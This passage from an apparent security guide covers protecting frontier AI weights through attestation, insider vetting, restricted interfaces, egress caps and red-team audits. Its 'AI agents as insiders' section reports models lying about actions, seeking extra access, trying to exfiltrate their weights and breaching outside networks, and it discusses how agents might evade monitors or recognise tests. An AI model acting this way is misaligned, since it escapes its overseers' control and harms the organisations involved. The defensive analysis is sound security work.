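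The list doesn't help if the attacker reaches a machine on it. Sakurai leaves that case to the organization's own physical security and purchasing. An OC4 attacker might get an agent hired as a data center technician, who would have the access required for this attack. The developer should therefore require two people for any work inside a server that holds weights, and inspect the server before it receives keys again.

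Physical security alone doesn't protect every processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind attestation keys on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The key service should reject processor models with known breaks of this kind, even if their attestation reports are valid.

### Emissions and the supply chain

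Chips also leak information through radio signals and power use. The SL5 draft covers this under PE-19(1) and requires shielded racks, partly because an advanced AI model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how far secure areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression. A developer that rents part of a building should also consider this, because a neighboring tenant on the same power supply might be able to measure the developer's electricity use.

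NVIDIA's confidential mode closes some leaks within the server. It disables the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and blocks remote maintenance tools from customer data. A separate mode for software developers turns the counters back on, so the key service should not release production keys to a GPU in that mode.

Someone could also tamper with a chip before it arrives. Under SR-5(2), the SL5 draft calls for testing a sample of accelerators to confirm that they block access by the host, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. This works well for finding a design fault that every chip shares, but poorly for finding sabotage of individual chips. If an attacker altered one of 8,000 chips, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 percent chance of including it. Attestation can expose a counterfeit that lacks a genuine key, but a genuine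 chip with an added backdoor might still pass.

The draft therefore adds physical inspection of critical hardware, using techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests (SR-10), and calls for chip makers to prevent tampering during design and manufacturing (SR-9(1)). A developer can do the inspections itself but has to rely on the manufacturer to prevent tampering at those earlier stages.

### Thousands of chips as one machine

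A frontier training run may use thousands of accelerators. If the hypothetical developer trains on 8,000, it needs 1,000 eight-GPU Blackwell servers or 112 Vera Rubin racks. NVIDIA's encrypted links protect traffic within each server or rack. Updates sent between servers or racks use the data center's network, which needs its own encryption. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's networking software can encrypt this traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, but the developer would have to test how encryption affects its own training run.

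Each of these machines must also pass attestation. NVIDIA describes this as typically a one-time event at startup, whereas the SL5 draft calls for continuous verification with a log that nobody can secretly change. In a 90-day training run, a server that passed on the first day might not be checked again until it restarts. The developer could repeat the check daily and whenever the job resumes from a checkpoint. The developer also needs spare servers, because engineers will be tempted to bypass the check if one failure can hold up 7,999 other chips.

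Researchers change their code constantly, and each new version can change the values the key service expects. If approving a version takes a day, researchers will look for ways around the process. A practical compromise is to let only a few stable low-level programs touch the weights, approve those programs carefully, and let researchers change settings that can't export data.

A developer with several sites should give each one its own key service and list of approved machines, so that an attacker who takes over one site can't approve machines at another. The SL5 draft's ban on network links between weight enclaves would limit joint training in any case.

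### Who does what in a rented cluster

Rack-scale encryption only partly replaces contractual trust in a cloud provider with cryptographic proof, although VentureBeat presents it as a replacement. Attestation can show that the provider's administrators haven't switched off the protection, but anyone with physical access to the machines can defeat the proof. Chuang and colleagues therefore advise users to make sure they trust their cloud operator. That can be awkward when the provider is also a competitor. Tech Edition's list, for example, includes SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models.

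The table shows a reasonable division of duties.

| Subject | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and firmware | Burns in keys, signs firmware, publishes known good values | Installs updates promptly | Refuses keys to chips with outdated firmware |
| Confidential computing | Builds the features | Supplies compatible hosts and turns the features on | Checks attestation before releasing a key |
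| Keys to the weights | No access | No access | Holds them and controls their release |
| Physical access | Builds in tamper protection | Guards the site, supervises technicians, certifies which machines it runs | Specifies the attacker and inspects the site |
| Code | Signs drivers | Maintains the host software | Reviews and signs its own programs |
| Supply chain | Controls its factories and suppliers | Inspects deliveries and passes on contract terms | Sets the terms and tests samples |

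A developer that rents its cluster may have no contract with the chip maker. It then has to put its hardware requirements into the cloud contract and have the provider pass them on to its suppliers. SA-4 covers security requirements in purchase contracts, and SR-3(3) extends a main contractor's obligations to its subcontractors. The SL5 draft recommends looking as far as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers.

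A provider's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or FedRAMP Certification can serve as evidence for the controls in the table that the provider runs for all its customers, such as guards, visitor records, staff screening and the disposal of drives. The developer should check that the certification's scope includes the building and service the developer rents. Only attestation can show that confidential computing is on for the developer's machines. A certificate of the kind Sakurai proposes would show that the provider manages a machine, but not how well the provider protects it.

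If the provider designed its guarding and staff screening to stop burglars and dishonest employees, the developer can rely on the provider's certificate up to about OC3. For OC4, the developer should negotiate additional measures, such as a locked area for its racks, two technicians for every repair, and notice before anyone opens a server.

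## Controlling insiders with access to weights

Guards, locked racks and attestation keep out unauthorized people, but the hypothetical developer lets 40 people read the weights. Any of them could copy the 1 TB file, as could a thief with a stolen login or a program running under one of their accounts. SP 800-53 has nearly all the personnel controls the developer needs, but the developer can reduce the risk further by reorganizing research so that hardly anyone has to read the file.

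### What the standards offer

| Measure | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001 | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each position by risk | PS-2 | Part of 6.1 | Which jobs can lead to the weights |
| Screening | PS-3 | 6.1 | How deep the checks go and when to repeat them |
| Access agreements | PS-6 | 6.2 and 6.6 | Which duties to add to confidentiality |
| Least privilege | AC-6 | 8.2 and 8.3 | Whether anyone's work requires reading the file |
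| Separation of duties | AC-5 | 5.3 | Which duties conflict |
| Two-person approval | AC-3(2) | None | Which actions need it |
| Logging | AU-2 | 8.15 | Which events to record |
| Insider threat program | PM-12 | No single equivalent | Whom to monitor, and how closely |

Most of the gaps are unset values, such as how often to rescreen staff. The personnel screening control, PS-3, is in all three of NIST's security baselines, according to CSF Tools' *PS-3*, but each organization decides when to screen people again. Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)* gives FedRAMP's intervals, which depend mostly on government clearances. FedRAMP requires a new investigation in the fifth year for a top secret clearance, the tenth for secret and the fifteenth for confidential, and none for low-risk positions. These intervals are of little use to a developer whose researchers hold no clearances.

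PS-3(3), one of the stricter enhancements, covers information that needs special protection, but only half of it fits a private company. The first half, as reprinted by Open Security Architecture, requires people to have access authorizations demonstrated by their official government duties, and a researcher at a private company has no such duties. The developer can still use the second half, which lets an organization add its own screening criteria.

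Screening works best on people who already have something to hide when they apply. RAND points out that a spy service can approach an employee without revealing whom it works for. It can pose as a transparency campaign to someone who thinks the company is too secretive, or ask for a small favor and then threaten to expose the employee for granting it. An honest applicant could pass every check and still help a foreign state without knowing it.

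An insider threat program is supposed to catch what screening misses. In its discussion of PM-12, NIST recommends using personnel records, because conflicts with colleagues and other signs of discontent often precede some kinds of insider crime. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. This is a good reason to make reporting easy, though it also suggests that colleagues noticed nothing in most cases.

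### Using a model without reading the file

Few research tasks require a copy of the weight file. RAND's SL3 measures therefore rule out direct read access to the weights, even for authorized users, unless some other constraint makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three interfaces that provide such a constraint.

Interface A is a small set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. To test a model, a researcher sends in text and receives text back. To fine-tune it, she uses one function that runs data forward through the model and another that passes corrections backward. Neither function returns the weights.

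Certification takes skill because a function that looks harmless can leak all the weights. For example, if a function returns one weight at a time, an engineer can copy them all by calling it repeatedly. RAND warns that an engineer can also extract the weights if she is allowed to write her own loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) and see the result.

Interface B lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data can leave it. RAND's example is 400 KB an hour, with total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Interface C has no output limit, but engineers work freely only inside a closed room on an isolated network, and nobody may bring in or take out a phone, a drive or any other device. It suits the most open-ended research but is expensive and hard to scale.

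RAND also suggests limiting each researcher who uses interface B to 1 GB a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take the hypothetical developer's 1 TB file, so the quota is strong protection against a single insider. It is much weaker against an attacker who takes over many accounts. RAND would allow up to 100 people this kind of access, and their quotas add up to 1.2 TB a year, more than the whole file. Even 50 accounts, the number in an example RAND gives elsewhere, would allow 600 GB a year. The developer should therefore set a total limit first and then divide it among the researchers.

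### From 40 readers to six custodians

The hypothetical developer could sort its 40 readers by what they do with the weights.

| Readers | Their work | New access | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Testing and fine-tuning | Interface A | Tests run as before, but new training methods need a security review |
| 12 | Debugging and inventing training methods | Interface B | They analyze results on the server and take out only summaries |
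| 6 | Studying how the model works internally | Interface C | They work on site, in a closed room |
| 6 | Storing, moving and backing up weights | Custodians | They can copy weights out, but never alone |

The first 16 people would notice little change. The 18 on interfaces B and C would be disrupted most, because popular software for debugging and interpretability research relies on full access to the weights. RAND notes that many such workflows satisfy none of its three interfaces. The developer would have to adapt these tools or build its own before removing anyone's access. Otherwise, researchers would look for ways around the new rules.

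The 12 people on interface B need a quota. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size, because a thief can compress the weights and may not need all of them. One percent of 100 GB is 1 GB a year, or about 7 MB a month for each researcher. RAND estimates that a person can read about 100 bits per second, so reading 7 MB would take a full working month. The quota is generous for text but far too small for downloading images or large tables of the model's internal values.

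RAND's SL3 caps direct access on an isolated network at 50 people and the ability to make copies at 20. The developer would be well below both. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 5 percent chance of being a spy or of working for one unknowingly. Among 40 readers who can each copy the file alone, the chance of at least one such person is 87 percent. Among six custodians it is 26 percent, but two-person approval means a theft would require two such people, and the chance of that is about 3 percent. This calculation treats the custodians as independent, so the real figure would be higher if one spy service recruited both.

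RAND calls for several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve every intentional copy of the full weights. Approving 2,160 hourly checkpoints one at a time would be impractical, but RAND allows a predetermined number of copies, so the developer could approve a training run's checkpoints, or the copies for its 50 inference servers, as one batch. A researcher who wanted an extra copy would need separate approval.

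The custodians must include anyone who can give themselves the same powers, such as the administrators of the login system and the key service, because a two-person rule for exports gives little protection if one administrator can switch it off. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), cites the case of Terry Childs, a network engineer who used his legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's network to deny the city control over parts of it.

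The interfaces' code needs the same protection, because a researcher who could change it without anyone else's approval could make the interfaces return the weights. SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to this code. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of, for example, 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

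SL4 also adds a hardware limit on everything that leaves the protected setup. RAND's example limit is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which for the developer is 50 GB a year, or about 0.14 GB a day. The developer chose 0.68 GB a day for its next enclave, about five times as much. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, but a developer planning for OC4 should either adopt the lower figure or record why it needs the higher one.

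At SL5, RAND proposes storing the weights in a tamper-resistant device that can only run or fine-tune the model, so that no one could extract them even if every custodian colluded. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, so the obstacle here is a lack of technology.

### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft assigns each position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The US government sorts its national security positions into three levels, based on the damage the holder could do (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*). The table shows what Thiergart and colleagues require at each SenL.

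| Level | Duties in the access agreement | Checks and monitoring | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality, acknowledgment of monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring | Between the two extremes |
| SenL-4 | Reporting travel, acknowledging two-person rules | Interviews with the employee and references | Between the two extremes |
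| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring | Every 13 months |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the application form for a US government clearance. The company reviews each position's level once a year and whenever its duties change. It also rescreens people who move to a more sensitive job or whose behavior triggers a warning.

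The hypothetical developer's six custodians would be SenL-5. Its six interpretability researchers could be too, since otherwise a SenL-5 colleague would have to escort them in their closed room and log what they did. The draft's rule that two people must always be present in that room also helps guard against someone photographing a screen or opening a server, which an approval system wouldn't detect.

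For operations on weights, AC-3(2) in the draft requires at least one of the two approvers to be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this with an approval system or by splitting a cryptographic key, so that neither person can decrypt the weights alone. A split key is stronger because an administrator might be able to bypass an approval system.

The draft's rescreening interval is oddly long at the highest security level. RAND calls for extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights at SL3, two levels lower. The government's five-year interval for top secret clearances is much longer than either, although a full government investigation goes deeper than a company's check. Under any of these schemes, a spy service could recruit a custodian the month after a check, so monitoring between checks probably matters more than whether the interval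 is 13 or 18 months. The developer could check public records every six months and repeat the interviews every 13 months.

### Private or government vetting

Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government clearance, and admit that private vetting is inherently limited. A company can ask the same questions as the government, but it can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, so an applicant who hides a link to a foreign intelligence service might well pass the vetting.

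Privacy law also restricts what a company can do after hiring. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether close monitoring is feasible in California, which has laws on personal data and background reports, or in Illinois, which regulates biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. A developer with custodians in San Francisco should therefore have lawyers review its monitoring plan before it counts PM-12 as complete.

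The main argument for government vetting is that it gives access to better information. At SL4, RAND recommends treating people with direct access to weights much like US personnel who work with nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. ClearanceJobs, a trade site that has an interest in such programs, imagines a national program in which cleared engineers build advanced AI under continuous vetting.

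However, a clearance does not guarantee that an insider is trustworthy. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency both spied while working for organizations that vet their staff. According to RAND, Cuba recruited Montes because of her views on US policy, and she went undetected for well over a decade.

There is also a legal obstacle, because the Department of Defense's clearance rules for private-sector employees concern access to classified information, and a commercial model's weights normally aren't classified. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts, information sharing and new legislation as possible ways around this. Each would give the government more influence over who may work on frontier models, which some developers and researchers would resist.

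The strongest objection to requiring clearances may be the effect on foreign staff. The Department of Defense's rules refer to security clearances for US citizens and to a "limited access authorization" for immigrants. SP 800-53 has an enhancement on citizenship, PS-3(4), and the SL5 draft leaves open how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard. If 15 of the developer's 40 readers were foreign nationals, requiring clearances for all readers could exclude more than a third of them.

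Restricted interfaces make this choice easier. If only the six custodians need a clearance and two of them are foreign nationals, two people have to change jobs instead of 15. A developer that plans for OC4 has a good case for seeking government help with its custodians, but a much weaker one for researchers who can use the model and can't take out the weights.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now write code, start experiments and manage servers, often with the permissions of the employee who launched them. Pistillo and colleagues argue that organizations should treat these agents as insiders because the agents have authorized access and can cause harm with it. US government definitions don't require malice, so an agent that leaks data by mistake also counts. But most programs define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", which leaves agents out.

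Pistillo and colleagues wrote for US government agencies and their contractors, but their argument applies equally to developers. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions, secretly sought more access and tried to exfiltrate their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior appeared in tests designed to provoke it and may not occur in normal use.

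Later events made the concern less theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

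Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes another OpenAI incident, in September, in which an agent evaded network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. In all three incidents the agents reached outside systems, which is different from stealing their own developer's weights. But they exceeded their authorization in real networks, so a developer can no longer assume that an agent will respect the limits set for it.

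The table shows how the usual insider controls apply to agents.

| Control | What carries over | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account management (AC-2) | Each agent gets its own account, an expiry date and a responsible employee | An agent that uses an employee's login is hard to tell apart from her in the logs |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Access only to what the current task needs | The assumption that an agent won't look for more |
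| Dual authorization (AC-3(2)) | People approve sensitive actions | Two agents running the same model aren't independent approvers |
| Logging (AU-2) | A record of every action, where agents can't edit it | People can't read the logs of thousands of agents |
| Screening (PS-3) | The principle of checking before granting access | An agent has no work history, references or criminal record |
| Access agreements (PS-6) | Written limits on each agent's task | An agent doesn't fear dismissal or prosecution |
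| Insider threat program (PM-12) | Monitoring, suspension of access and investigation | Personnel records and colleagues' observations |

The identity and privilege controls apply best to AI models because they restrict what an account can do, whoever or whatever is using it. The personnel controls rely on background, reputation and fear of punishment, so they apply badly, and Pistillo and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A company can also run a thousand copies of one model, and a flaw in one copy is likely to be in all of them, so rotating approvers would achieve little if they were all copies of the same model.

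An agent should therefore never be a custodian or count as one of the two approvers for an export. An agent's output should also count against the quota of the employee who started it, not a quota of its own. If 500 agents each had the 7 MB a month that a researcher gets on interface B, they could together take out 42 GB a year, 42 times the developer's limit.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend replacing screening with adversarial testing, in which testers put an agent in a realistic copy of its future job and try to provoke it into misusing its access. They also recommend continuous monitoring that can block an action, and controls that still hold if the agent deceives both the testers and the monitors. Organizations should also define which behavior disqualifies a model and who then revokes its access. The hypothetical developer could write most of this into its existing AC-2, AC-6 and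 PM-12 entries, where the gaps are values it has not yet set.

The adversarial test is harder to specify because no standard states how many clean runs would show that an agent is safe to leave near the weights. An agent that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent test runs without a failure. It might also recognize that it is being tested. Because the standards lack this test, the developer should give agents only interface A, and should withhold even that from each new version of a model until it has been through the same trials.

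## Testing and auditing the result

The hypothetical developer now has an entry for almost every control that protects its weights. It still has to find out whether those controls work and whether together they would stop an OC4 operation. Ordinary security assessments can establish the first but rarely the second.

### What each assessment looks at

In an ISO/IEC 27001 certification audit, auditors first read the company's documents, such as its risk assessment and statement of applicability. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow those documents. For example, they might check that ten of last year's weight exports each had two approvals. They don't normally try to export a file without approval.

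SP 800-53A, NIST's companion volume on assessment, covers each control individually and gives assessors three methods. They can examine documents, settings and logs, interview the people responsible, or test the safeguard by using it. For AC-3(2), the dual authorization control, an assessor could examine the approval settings, ask a custodian how exports work, and then have that custodian try to export a file alone. The attempt might reveal that the software accepts two approvals from the same person, which an assessor could easily miss when relying on documents and an interview. But organizations choose which methods to use and how thoroughly, so a finding of "satisfied" may rest on documents and interviews without any testing.

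FedRAMP assessors do similar work on cloud services and add penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. The experts mostly try to reach customers' data, for example by getting from one customer's account into another's.

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on the controls that a service provider describes. A Type 1 report covers their design on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. The exceptions are worth reading even if the overall opinion is favorable, because one could concern the system that stores the weights.

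| Assessment | What a pass lets the developer claim about weight theft |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | It has a working process for managing the risk of theft at the sites in scope |
| SP 800-53A assessment | The assessed controls work as the developer specified them |
| FedRAMP Certification | The copies of the weights inside the certified service have the documented protections |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls it described worked during the stated months, apart from the listed exceptions |
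| Penetration test | One team, with a certain amount of time and certain rules, did or didn't reach the weights |

Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's own work from those that apply independent methods. For example, an auditor who reads the developer's record of its exfiltration tests is confirming its work, while a team that tries to move a file out itself produces new evidence. Most certification audits are closer to confirmation.

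### Why a full set of controls doesn't prove a level

None of these claims specifies an attacker, whereas RAND defines SL4 by the attacker it should stop. An assessor can confirm that a developer has implemented every control on RAND's SL4 list, but not that those controls would stop that attacker, because the list is based on expert judgment.

An attacker also needs only one route to the weights. If assessors pass 299 of the developer's 300 controls, but the one that fails lets a technician restore an old backup of the weights onto an unmonitored machine, the developer can still lose the whole model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that several layers of defense may look strong on paper, but that an attacker can adapt and find a way through the holes in each one. They therefore want active attacks to be a core part of security audits.

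A crosswalk should record "implements the SL4 list" and "has evidence of stopping OC4" in separate columns, because a developer can truthfully claim the first long before the second.

### How much a failed attack proves

Suppose the developer hires ten teams, one after another, and none of them gets the weights. The true success rate of such attacks could still be well above zero, because a team with a 10 percent chance of success fails nine times out of ten. The usual way to express this uncertainty is an upper 95 percent bound, which for n independent exercises without a success is:

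**Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For ten exercises, the bound is 26 percent. At that true success rate, ten exercises in a row would fail only 5 percent of the time, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The table also shows the cost of running the exercises at the full budgets RAND gives for OC2 and OC4 attackers.

| Exercises without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Cost at OC2 budgets | Cost at OC4 budgets |
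|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 3 | 63% | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 10 | 26% | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 59 | 5% | $590,000 | $590 million |
| 299 | 1% | $3 million | $3 billion |

A company that relies on one clean penetration test a year has therefore learned very little about the success rate. It can collect good statistics on OC2 attackers for less than the cost of a few engineers, but no company will pay for 59 OC4 operations, each with 100 people working for a year. Even with a bound of 5 percent, a state that made ten independent attempts could have up to a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

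The formula also assumes that nothing changes between exercises. If the sixth team succeeds and the developer repairs the flaw, the five earlier failures were against a different system, so the count for the repaired one starts at zero. Ten exercises by one firm using the same tools are also not independent, because the firm may miss the same weakness every time.

The result applies only to attackers like those the developer hired. Ten teams that each spent six weeks on the network but never tried to bribe a technician provide no evidence about bribery. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a simulated state attacker gets in, a real one with similar skills probably can too, but a real state might still succeed where the simulated one failed.

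AI systems could make repeated exercises much cheaper. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range is $168, so 59 runs would cost about $10,000. But runs of one model are likely to miss the same weaknesses, and they cover only digital attacks. They can also cause unintended breaches, such as the three that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* traces to a misconfigured third-party test environment. The developer should run such tests on an isolated replica of its network.

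### Testing against a chosen attacker

Financial regulators have a more realistic test. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a similar framework, in 2018. Both use threat-led testing, in which specialists first research who would attack a particular bank and how. A hired red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems for weeks or months. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the test, so the defenders react as they would to a real intrusion.

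If the red team gets stuck, the control group can help, for example by giving it an employee's login. An OC4 operation could spend months obtaining that login, but a red team with less time can skip that step and test what happens next. Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the exercise together to see what the defenders missed. TIBER-EU has no pass mark, which reduces the temptation to hire a weak team.

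The hypothetical developer could use the same approach, with a dummy model as the target. The dummy should have the same format and size as the real 1 TB file but contain random numbers, and it should sit in the same storage behind the same controls. A red team that copies out the dummy has shown that theft is possible, and has done so without putting the real weights at risk.

Testers can also use the dummy file to test the egress limit. They can push it through all of the training site's connections at once for 24 hours and add up what arrives outside. If 14 GB arrives, the 10 GB daily cap isn't holding, and a full theft would take 71 days instead of 100.

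An auditor should check the attestation logs to confirm that every decryption key released by the key service has a matching valid attestation report, certified machine and approved firmware. A release missing any of these is a failure, whatever the written policy requires. Even a complete log does not prove that the chips would resist a physical attack.

### Connecting the evidence to the attacker

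Since the developer can't run enough OC4 exercises for a statistical result, it has to argue from smaller tests. Companies in safety-critical industries often write such an argument down as a safety case, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review these arguments as well as the raw test results. For the training site, the developer might claim that an OC4 attacker who controls a machine there can't send out a usable copy before the security team stops it. The claim depends on three steps:

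1. At most 10 GB leaves the site in a day. The evidence is the monthly test with the dummy file.
2. A usable copy takes at least six days to send. The evidence is the research on compressing weights to a sixteenth of their size, which mostly used small models.
3. The security team will notice within six days. The evidence has to come from trial leaks that the team doesn't know about.

Suppose testers start 30 one-day leaks over a year and the security team catches six, or 20 percent. At that daily detection rate, a theft lasting 25 days would go unnoticed less than 1 percent of the time, but one lasting six days would go unnoticed 26 percent of the time. The third step therefore fails against a thief who shortens the theft by compressing the weights heavily.

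The developer could improve its monitoring or cut the cap to 2.5 GB a day, which would lengthen a theft from six days to 25. At the present cap, the team would have to notice about 39 percent of one-day leaks, or 12 out of 30, to catch 95 percent of six-day thefts. These figures are optimistic if a thief uses one method throughout, because monitoring that misses it on the first day may miss it every day. Testers should therefore vary their methods and report the detection rate for each.

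A written argument also makes it easier to tell when a result has expired. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions change. The developer's result for the first step would lapse after a network change, and its choice of six days would need revisiting if someone showed that thieves can compress a frontier model further.

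### A one-page test plan

The plan below covers OC4 attacks on the final weights, the late checkpoints and their keys. Three people outside the security operations team know about the unannounced tests and can stop them. Results go to a senior manager who isn't responsible for the research schedule.

| Test | What the testers do | When | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Search storage, backups and research machines for weight files | Every three months | They find a copy that isn't on the list |
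| Two-person approval | Have one custodian try to export weights, decrypt them and change the approval rules alone | Every month | Any attempt succeeds |
| Egress cap | Push the dummy file through all of the training site's connections for 24 hours | Every month and after network changes | More than 10 GB arrives outside |
| Detection | Start 30 unannounced one-day leaks by various methods | Over the year | The security team catches fewer than 12 |
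| Inference responses | Hide dummy data in the responses of a test server they control | Every month and after changes to the model, network or serving software | No alarm, or a usable share above 0.5 percent |
| Key service | Request keys from an uncertified machine and from one with outdated firmware | Every week, automatically | The service releases a key |
| Staff | Approach custodians and technicians with fake job offers and requests for favors, within limits set by lawyers | Every year | Someone cooperates or doesn't report the approach |
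| Attack exercise | Imitate an OC4 operation for six months, starting with one employee's login | Every year, with a different outside team | The team copies out the dummy file |

The first seven tests are cheap enough to repeat, so they provide most of the data. The attack exercise yields only one result a year, but it is the only test in which someone combines the weaknesses that the others examine separately. If the outside team fails, the developer should find out how far it got and which control stopped it, because it is worse for the team to have reached the weight storage and run out of time than to have never got past the login system.

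### What other industries learned about enforcement

A developer that writes its own test plan can quietly stop following it. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how other US industries deal with this problem. It reports seven case studies, although its table lists eight. The cases include nuclear power, chemical plants, health care, the electric grid, payment cards and defense contracting. The researchers also reviewed literature and conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

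They identified four elements that a compliance regime needs, and their cases show what happens when one is weak:

- **Leadership and institutional capacity.** The office that enforces HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose.
- **Security requirements.** The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and some plants found it no longer relevant.
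- **Compliance verification.** The Pentagon let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic safeguards such as multifactor authentication.
- **Enforcement.** The electricity industry's standards body couldn't compel companies to follow its rules until Congress gave it the power to penalize them in 2005.

For weight security, the most useful evidence is the evidence against self-assessment. Health regulators relied on self-assessment at first and found widespread noncompliance once they began auditing. Independent checks can also fail. Some scanning tools used to certify payment companies didn't consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

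Mitch and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. They spoke with relatively few current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during a change of administration. Public data on security performance was also too limited to show which regimes produce the best security, so their study is better evidence about what makes companies comply than about what prevents theft.

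One proposal outlines three possible regimes for AI and a fourth option of voluntary cooperation. Under one regime, an industry consortium could certify its members, which would burden companies least but might lead to lenient rules. Under another, the government could extend FedRAMP to require that developers obtain authorization before agencies use their models. This could apply security rules to the development environments that FedRAMP may now leave out.

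The strictest option is a law with mandatory standards. In the example Mitch and colleagues sketch, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to prevent sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering their weights. Regulators would inspect the developers, and government teams would attack their systems. A serious violation could bring a $10 million penalty, plus another for each day it went unfixed. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option for every situation, since the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI could become.

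The strict option states the right outcome, but an inspector would need a way to verify it. A government team that attacks each developer once a year would find serious weaknesses, which alone may justify the program. If one year's attack found none, the upper bound on the team's success rate would still be 95 percent.

### Who could assess SL4 or SL5

Commercial red teams can probably imitate OC3 attackers well, since an operation with ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million resembles a large consulting project. A private firm can't lawfully reproduce all of OC4, which also includes intercepted communications, agents on the target's staff and legal protection from a government.

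Government agencies have more of the necessary experience. Mitch and colleagues note that NSA and CISA teams already provide free penetration testing to defense contractors. But an agency would have reason to hold back the best undisclosed vulnerabilities it knows of, because using one in a test could reveal it. A developer outside the United States may not want the NSA in its network, and even an American developer would be giving a government agency a detailed list of its weaknesses.

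Secrecy makes assessment harder. A report that explains how testers reached the weights would help a thief do the same, so only a few people can read it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats outside assessors' access as a security risk in itself and recommends limiting it in time. The developer should give its testers dummy weights and protect their reports as strictly as its cryptographic keys.

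The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does little to involve outside assessors. It includes no controls from SP 800-53's assessment family, so it adds no penetration testing requirements, and it relies on companies to accredit their own buildings.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about self-accreditation. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing had come to certify 96 percent of the plane's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but 39 percent of them reported undue pressure from management.

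Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor must take on trust from the company. They equate the lowest with the best current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels. A developer could claim SL4 based on an audit at the lowest assurance level, which would be modest evidence for an ambitious claim, so a mapping should state both levels.

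For now, a combination of assessors is the most realistic choice. A certification body can check the management process, a hardware laboratory can examine the chips, and a commercial red team can attack the whole system. A government team could then try the methods that private firms can't use. The developer could reasonably describe the result as "tested against OC3, with a reviewed argument for OC4". There is no comparable basis yet for claiming SL5, and the people best able to judge that claim work for governments.

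### What outsiders have published

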